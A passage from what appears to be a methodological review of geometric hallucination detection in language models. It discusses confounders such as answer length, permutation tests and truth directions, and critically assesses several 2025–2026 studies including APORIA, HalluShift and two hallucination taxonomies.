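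**Stratified permutation** keeps all the answers but shuffles the labels separately within each length category. Suppose a prompt has 75 short answers, 24 of them true, and 75 long ones, 5 of them true. One coordinate of the embedding is 1 for short answers and 0 for long ones, so it is related to truth only through length. Its average is 0.83 for true answers and 0.42 for hallucinated ones. Shuffling the labels across all 150 answers would almost never produce such a large gap, which is about four standard deviations from zero. Shuffling within the two length categories always produces exactly the same gap, so the gap does not count as evidence of an effect of truth. Wide length categories leave some confounding, because answers in the same category can still differ in length, while narrow ones may contain only true or only hallucinated answers.

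A **conditional two-sample test** has the null hypothesis that true and hallucinated answers with the same confounder values have the same distribution of embeddings. It does not require sorting the answers into categories.

1. Predict the probability that each answer is true from its prompt, model, length and other confounders, but not from its embedding.
2. Draw new labels at random with these probabilities.
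3. Compute the test statistic for the new labels.
4. Repeat the last two steps many times, and calculate the p-value as in a permutation test.

The p-value is only as reliable as the predicted probabilities. Rajen Shah and Jonas Peters proved in 2020 that with a continuous confounder, such as exact length, a test that is valid for every possible distribution cannot have useful power. The analyst must therefore make some assumption about how the confounder acts.

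Similar checks exist for detectors. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) measured AUC separately in four groups of outputs of increasing length. Its detector scored between 0.955 and 0.980 in each group, so differences in length between the groups cannot explain its performance. *The First Token Knows* (2026) calculated the correlation between a confidence score and answer length after removing the effect of correctness. The correlation nearly disappeared on one data set, but on another it remained at −0.18 and −0.17 for two of the three models. To test whether the score tracks correctness among answers of equal length, the analyst would have to remove the effect of length instead.

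When a confounder is hard to measure, **negative controls** can help. The analyst applies the same method to comparisons where hallucination cannot cause a difference, such as short true answers against long ones, or two models on questions that both answered correctly. If these differences are as large as the one between true and hallucinated answers, the original result is weak evidence about hallucination.

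Adjustment can also remove part of a real effect. If a model hallucinates by adding invented details, hallucination makes the answer longer, and matching for length removes the resulting difference in embeddings along with the confounding. The adjusted result shows only whether true and hallucinated answers of the same length differ.

### What APORIA's own checks rule out

Ricco and colleagues repeated their analysis with stemmed text, other encoders and a second judge. The ratios below compare between-group with within-group distance in the original embedding space.

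| Change | Ratio before and after | What it makes unlikely | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stemming the answers | 1.13 and 1.11 | Word endings cause the difference | Names, length, added content |
| Three other encoders | 1.13 and 1.10 to 1.13 | The result is peculiar to one encoder | Properties that sentence encoders share |
| Gemini's labels instead of Claude's, for one question | 1.15 and 1.15 | The result for that question depends on the choice between these judges | Errors that both judges make, and other questions |

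Stemming changes an answer only mildly, keeping the same names and about as many words. Embeddings of the stemmed and original answers had an average cosine similarity of 0.93. But after stemming, the observed Wasserstein distance exceeded its shuffled average by 0.51, a quarter less than the 0.68 before. Word endings may therefore contribute a little to the difference.

The four encoders belong to the same family and are designed to give similar texts similar vectors. Each should place answers with the same name close together, so their agreement can't show whether the difference comes from shared names or from hallucination. The second judge might also be as strict as Claude about additional information. A more demanding check would be to replace every name with the same placeholder before embedding the answers. If true answers were still closer together than hallucinated ones, shared names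 could not be the whole explanation.

### What geometric metrics measure

Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, changed one property of an answer at a time. They started with 550 questions with correct numerical answers: 400 multiplications, 70 dates of historical events and 80 counts of repeated words. Each response followed a template, such as "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438." They then made the number wrong, inserted a word such as "maybe", replaced the question with another, repeated the response with inconsistent numbers, or cut it short. Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) read each version, and the researchers calculated three scores from its internal activations.

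- **Hidden score** measures the volume spanned by the hidden states of the tokens, on a logarithmic scale and divided by the number of tokens.
- **Matrix entropy** measures how evenly the hidden states spread over different directions.
- **Attention score** measures how much attention each token pays to itself.

These scores describe the tokens within a single response, not the distance between groups of answers. The table gives their AUC for the strongest version of each change, with the three kinds of question combined. An AUC well below 0.5 means the change lowered the score.

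| Score | Wrong number | Less confident | Irrelevant | Incoherent | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden score | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.83 |
| Matrix entropy | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| Attention score | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.83 |

All three scores responded much more strongly to irrelevance than to a wrong number. This matters for any study whose hallucinated group includes both, as APORIA's does. The figures for wrong numbers may even be slightly too high, because Yeats and colleagues report the best of 32 layers in each case.

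The AUCs in the confidence column don't measure how the scores respond to doubt alone, because the inserted word in the strongest version was "not", which turns a correct response into a false one.

Length could explain much of the difference in the last two columns. The incoherent responses repeat the sentence four times, and the incomplete ones stop after 70% of it. The maximum matrix entropy grows with the number of tokens, and matrix entropy was higher for the long responses and mostly lower for the short ones. The other two scores should tend to fall as a text gets longer, because later tokens add less new volume and divide their attention among more tokens. Both scores were lower for the long responses and higher for the short ones. Yeats and colleagues did not test this explanation. A test would require coherent and incoherent responses of equal length.

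Topic had a large effect too. For wrong numbers, the hidden score had an AUC of 0.92 on multiplication, 0.69 on history and 0.53 on counting, but only 0.57 when the researchers combined the three. Typical scores varied so much between topics that they hid the effect of a wrong number.

To correct for this, Yeats and colleagues compared each response with six copies in which they had changed the answer by 1, 2 or 5 in either direction. They subtracted the copies' average score from the response's score and divided by the copies' standard deviation. With the three kinds of question combined, the AUC for slightly wrong numbers rose from about 0.55 to 0.96 for the hidden score and matrix entropy, and to 0.89 for the attention score. This is a form of matching, because the copies have the same topic and wording as the original and nearly the same length. The method is easy to apply to numbers,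 but for a question about who won a prize, the analyst would have to supply plausible alternative names, and differences in how familiar the names are to the model could become a new confounder.

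## Is there one region for hallucinations or one for each question?

A classifier can separate true from hallucinated answers to every question in a study and still fail on a new question, because the direction that separates them may differ from question to question. Suppose a model answers one question about a Nobel Prize and one about a film award, and the embeddings of its answers form round clouds in a plane, each with standard deviation 1.

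| Question | Centre of the true answers | Centre of the hallucinated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nobel Prize | (−2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Film award | (0, −2) | (0, 2) |

Hallucinated answers lie to the right of the true ones for the Nobel question and above them for the film question. Within each question, the best boundary misclassifies only 2.3% of answers. But the vertical line that separates the Nobel answers splits both the true and the hallucinated film answers in half, so it does no better than guessing on the film question. The hallucinated film answers are also no closer to the hallucinated Nobel answers than to the true ones.

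An analyst with labeled answers to both questions could still draw a diagonal boundary that misclassifies 7.9% of all answers. These two questions can therefore share a boundary even though their directions are at right angles, but a shared boundary becomes less accurate as more such questions are added. If 100 questions have directions at right angles to one another, the best shared boundary misclassifies 42% of answers. It misclassifies half of the answers to a new question whose direction is at right angles to all the others. Evidence for a common region must therefore come from questions that the analyst did not use to draw the boundary.

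### How similar are APORIA's directions?

Ricco and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between APORIA's Fisher directions across models as well as across prompts.

| Pairs compared | Average cosine | Standard deviation | Standard deviation expected for absolute values centred on chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different prompts, same model | 0.058 | 0.045 | 0.044 |
| Same prompt, different models | 0.145 | 0.089 | 0.110 |
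| All pairs pooled | 0.055 | 0.042 | 0.042 |

Random directions in 384 dimensions are nearly at right angles. Their cosines average zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.051, and the absolute values average about 0.041. Whether 0.058 exceeds chance therefore depends on whether the cosines are signed or absolute, which Ricco and colleagues don't specify when they give these figures.

The standard deviations suggest that the reported averages are of absolute cosines. If the signed cosines follow a normal distribution around zero, the standard deviation of their absolute values is 0.76 times the average of those absolute values. The last column shows this prediction, which is close to the reported standard deviation in the first and third rows. Signed cosines would fit less well. An average of 0.058 would then mean that all the directions share a small common component, and if the rest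 of each direction were random, the cosines would have a standard deviation of about 0.048, which is higher than the reported value.

If the values are unsigned, 0.058 is only slightly above the chance level of 0.041, and even that excess may not be real, because embeddings vary more in some directions than in others, which raises the chance level. Random directions would have an average absolute cosine of 0.058 if they varied equally in about 190 dimensions, and 0.126 if they varied equally in 40. The comparison across prompts therefore gives no clear evidence of a common direction.

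The sign of the cosine also matters for prediction. Tadej Pogačar won the Tour de France in 2020 and Jonas Vingegaard won it in 2022. If a model's answers for each year include both riders, the direction from hallucinated to true answers points towards Pogačar for 2020 and towards Vingegaard for 2022. The absolute cosine between these directions could be close to 1, but a boundary fitted to one year would misclassify most answers for the other.

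If 0.058 were a signed average instead, the directions' common component could be useful. The average of many prompts' directions would have a cosine of about 0.24 (the square root of 0.058) with a typical new prompt's direction. If true and hallucinated answers formed round clouds with centres four standard deviations apart, this average direction would classify answers to new prompts with an AUC of about 0.75, compared with 0.5 if the prompts' directions were unrelated.

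The average cosine of 0.145 for the same prompt probably reflects real agreement between models, partly because the standard deviation is smaller than expected for cosines centred on zero. Different models' true answers to a question also usually give the same name, so their embeddings should be close together. Their wrong answers can differ, which would keep the agreement low.

However, estimates of the same direction can have low similarity because each one is noisy. Suppose two samples, each with 29 true and 121 hallucinated answers, come from the same pair of round clouds in 384 dimensions. If the clouds' centres are one standard deviation apart, the lines joining each sample's true and hallucinated means have an average cosine of about 0.06. At three standard deviations, the average is about 0.35.

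Two additional calculations would make the published cosines easier to interpret.

- **A ceiling:** split each prompt's answers into random halves, find a direction in each half and compare the two. The comparison across prompts should then also use directions from half-samples.
- **A chance level:** shuffle the labels within each prompt, find the directions again and recompute the signed average. This accounts for the uneven variance of real embeddings.

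Ricco and colleagues also conclude that differences related to hallucination concentrate along "a low-dimensional direction in semantic embedding space". But with two groups, Fisher's method always returns a single direction, whatever the data look like. If the directions for 200 prompts are unrelated, they may span up to 200 dimensions. One regularisation setting, λ = 1.2, suits all ten models, but this doesn't show that the models share a direction, because λ only controls how strongly the method corrects for the spread within groups.

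### Testing a rule on new questions

Instead of comparing directions, an analyst can test for a common region directly by fitting one rule on some prompts and computing its AUC within each of the others. Holding out whole topics or data sets makes the test stricter. In APORIA, for example, an analyst could train on the 58 sport templates and test on the other 42. To get a p-value, the analyst shuffles the labels within each test prompt, recomputes the average AUC and repeats this many times. The rule doesn't need to be refitted after each shuffle, because it was fitted without the test labels.

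A significant result can still be too weak to use. With 29 true and 121 hallucinated answers, the AUC for one prompt varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.060. The average over 50 prompts has a standard deviation of 0.0085, so an average AUC of 0.52 would be significant at the 5% level. The analyst should therefore compare a rule's AUC on new prompts with the AUC of a rule fitted to other answers to those same prompts. If the first is almost as high as the second, the direction is largely shared across prompts. An average near 0.5 on new prompts suggests the direction is specific to the training prompts, and an average well below 0.5 means it tends to reverse on new ones.

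A common direction is a weaker claim than a common region. Suppose hallucinated answers always lie four standard deviations to the right of the true answers to the same question, but the answers' positions vary between questions over a range of 100 standard deviations. The AUC within each question will be nearly 1, yet no single threshold will separate true from hallucinated answers across all questions. To claim a common region, an analyst needs to use the same threshold for every prompt and report balanced accuracy on new prompts.

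APORIA's published results don't include such a test, and Ricco and colleagues describe transfer across prompts and tasks as a next step. Their public data set already contains the labels needed for the test.

### Truth directions in hidden states

A sentence encoder that receives only the answer gives it the same embedding whatever the question was. A language model's hidden states can depend on both the question and the answer, so a single direction that separates true from hallucinated answers across questions is more plausible there. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite scores, without using truth labels. In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that directions fitted on some sets of simple true and false statements also separated true from false statements in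 other sets. Researchers call these "truth directions".

Later results give less support for a single region when the questions vary. Hadas Orgad and colleagues reported at the ICLR conference in 2025 that error detectors trained on a model's hidden states often failed on other data sets. The same year, Waïss Azizian and colleagues found that linear classifiers trained on different tasks had little in common and did not work on other tasks. They suggest this is because hidden states from different tasks form separate clusters.

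Dasgupta, Nath and colleagues (2025), in *HALLUSHIFT*, compared several detectors on four sets of questions. With Llama 2, CCS had an AUC of 0.61 on TruthfulQA, 0.61 on TriviaQA, 0.50 on CoQA and 0.75 on TyDi QA. These results don't test transfer between data sets, but they show that CCS did not find a reliable direction even within some of them.

Their own method, HalluShift, doesn't use the position of the hidden states directly. It works as follows.

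1. For each token of an answer, compare the model's internal state at one layer with its state two layers later, using the Wasserstein distance and cosine similarity.
2. Average these measurements over all the tokens.
3. Add features based on token probabilities, such as the model's lowest confidence in any token it chose.
4. Train a small neural network to turn all the features into a hallucination score.

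A detector trained on TruthfulQA had an AUC of 0.884 on TyDi QA, compared with 0.876 for one trained on TyDi QA itself. The difference is too small to count as an improvement, but the detector clearly still worked well on a different set of questions. Dasgupta and colleagues report only a small loss of performance across four data sets in all.

This result concerns how an answer's internal states change from layer to layer, so it doesn't show that hallucinated answers share a region. Two answers could change by the same amount while lying far apart. Some of the transfer may also come from the token probabilities. On TruthfulQA, the AUC was 0.815 for the Wasserstein features alone, 0.846 for both kinds of layer comparison together, and 0.899 for the full method. Dasgupta and colleagues could find out what transfers by testing each group of features separately across data sets.

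The method's AUC also compares answers to different questions. The model gave one answer per question, always taking the most probable next token, so the researchers could not measure how well the method separates true and hallucinated answers to the same question. The detector might partly recognise difficult questions. The labels could also affect the AUC, because the researchers judged answers by their similarity to a reference answer, using a score called BLEURT. If BLEURT rates long or unusually worded answers the same way in both data sets, a detector could learn that pattern from one and apply it to the other.

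In *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies via Internal State Analysis*, Mao, Kaushik and colleagues (2025) studied the overall shape of hidden states. Their data set, FalseCite, pairs false claims with misleading or invented citations. They tested GPT-4o-mini, Falcon-7B and Mistral-7B on it and found that deceptive citations increased hallucination, especially in GPT-4o-mini. When plotted, the hidden states tended to trace a horn-like shape whether or not the model had hallucinated.

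True and hallucinated answers share a horn shape in Mao and colleagues' plots, which suggests that whatever causes this shape is not specific to hallucination. Their distributions could still differ, because the two kinds of answer could occupy different parts of the horn or differ along a direction that the plots leave out. The plots therefore can't show whether a truth direction exists.

### Types of hallucination and their geometry

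Hallucinations might have no common region because the word covers several kinds of error. In early 2026, two researchers proposed taxonomies in which each kind of error has its own geometric signature.

Matic Korun's first paper, *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry*, distinguishes three types.

- **Center-drift:** with a vague prompt, the model falls back on common words near the centre of the embedding space.
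- **Wrong-well convergence:** the model settles on a cluster of words that fit together but don't fit the context.
- **Coverage gap:** the prompt combines ideas that were absent from the training data, and the model produces words that belong to no clear cluster.

The evidence comes from static token embeddings, the fixed vectors that a model assigns to the words in its vocabulary before it reads any text. In all 11 models, words were on average closer to the centre of their own cluster than to the centres of other clusters, and opposites such as "hot" and "cold" marked out an axis within clusters. In nine models, the relation between a word's rarity and the length of its vector was significantly curved. Korun did not analyse generated answers, and acknowledges that the proposed detector is untested on standard data sets. Static embeddings alone can't show whether an answer is true, because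 a word such as "Sydney" has the same vector in a true answer as in a false one.

A second paper, *From Prerequisites to Predictions* (Korun, 2026), tested the taxonomy on text generated by GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters. Korun wrote 15 prompts for each type and had the model continue each one for 60 tokens. The prompts included "The" for center-drift, "The bank announced record levels of" for wrong-well convergence and "The xenoplasmic refractometry of late-Holocene" for coverage gaps. He repeated the experiment 20 times for static embeddings and 20 times for hidden states.

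The predicted regions did not appear. In the static embeddings, between 65% and 71% of the tokens fell in the center-drift region, whichever type of hallucination the prompt was meant to produce. Center-drift and wrong-well convergence were indistinguishable in both kinds of embedding. The coverage-gap prompts differed from the others only in the length of their vectors. Their static vectors were longer on average (3.22 compared with 3.11), and the difference from the wrong-well prompts was significant in 18 of 20 runs. Their hidden states were shorter in 19 of 20 runs, but the difference from either other type was significant in at most four runs.

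Korun attributes the longer static vectors to the rarer words that technical prompts call for, so the difference may reflect topic rather than hallucination. He labelled each text by the intended effect of its prompt, without checking whether the text was true, and a continuation of "The" may not answer anything. The 20 runs reused the same 45 prompts, so their agreement shows that the result is stable for those prompts but doesn't show that it would hold for new ones. Korun did account for dependence within a text by treating prompts as the observations, and he found that tests on individual tokens overstated significance by a factor of 4 to 16.

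The other taxonomy, *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026), does use labelled answers. It distinguishes answers that ignore a supplied source, answers that invent content unlike a plausible reply, and factual errors that keep the wording and form of a correct answer. All the tests use sentence encoders.

For answers based on a source, Marín divides the angle between the answer and the question by the angle between the answer and the source. A ratio below 1 means the answer is closer to the question than to the source, which he takes as a sign that the model ignored the source. On 10,000 questions from HaluEval, a data set whose false answers ChatGPT wrote on request, the ratio had an average AUC of 0.81 over five encoders. Cosine similarity between question and answer did better, at 0.94, so these data give little reason to prefer the ratio as a detector.

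To study invented content, Marín wanted false answers that didn't come from asking a model to fabricate them, so he had a non-expert answer 212 questions from memory. He kept the true and false answers in each pair similar in length. He then used four encoders to measure how often the true answer was closer to the question than the false one, against the 50% expected from guessing.

| Source of the false answers | True answer closer to the question | Similarity between true and false answers |
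|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, written by ChatGPT | 88–97% | 0.10–0.78 |
| The non-expert | 69–78% | 0.72–0.92 |
| Claude, for the same 212 questions | 73–76% | 0.86–0.96 |

The lower rates on the 212 questions suggest that HaluEval makes detection look easier than it is. Success also varied by subject. The true answer was closer in 87.8% of pairs on subjects that call for explanations, but in only 56.9% on subjects such as programming, where answers follow a fixed template. One person wrote all the human answers, so some of these patterns may be specific to that person's writing.

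Marín's other score relies on a common direction. It represents each answer as a shift from the question's embedding to the answer's, and averages these shifts over known true answers. A new answer scores highly if its shift points the same way as the average. In the first version of the paper, this score had an AUC of 0.81 within data sets but 0.50 when the average came from another data set. The mean signed cosine between the average directions of different data sets was −0.07. Because these directions come from true answers only, they show that the shift from question to answer depends on the data set, but they don't show whether the difference between true and false answers does too.

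That version also reported an AUC of 0.96 for a single direction on 142 invented answers. But a language model had written the true answers and a person had written the false ones, so the score may reflect who wrote each answer rather than whether it was true.

For the third type, Marín predicts that no rule based on these angles will work. For example, "Canberra" and "Sydney" fit a question about the capital of Australia equally well. He tested the prediction on TruthfulQA, which pairs true answers with common misconceptions for 817 questions. The score based on average shifts had an AUC of 0.535 on held-out questions, and its 95% interval included 0.5. Logistic regression on the full embeddings reached 0.731, which Marín attributes to style, because the true answers are longer and more cautious. This explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require pairs matched for length and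 tone.

Plain cosine similarity had an AUC of 0.365 on TruthfulQA, so false answers were usually closer to the question than true ones. On HaluEval, true answers were usually closer. A detector trained on HaluEval to flag answers far from the question would therefore do worse than guessing on TruthfulQA. This reversal is the study's clearest evidence against one geometric rule for all hallucinations.

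Marín's types are hard to test independently because he defines the second and third by whether an answer's embedding lies outside or inside the region of plausible replies. When his score did worse than a competing method on a set of biographies, he attributed the result to the data mixing the two types. To test that explanation, annotators would have to sort the errors by type without seeing the embeddings or scores.

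His prediction about "Canberra" and "Sydney" is compatible with APORIA's results. An encoder gives the two names different vectors, so a classifier trained on labelled answers to that question can learn which name is correct. As with *Parasite* and the two film awards, the rule it learned would fail on a question whose correct answer is "Sydney".
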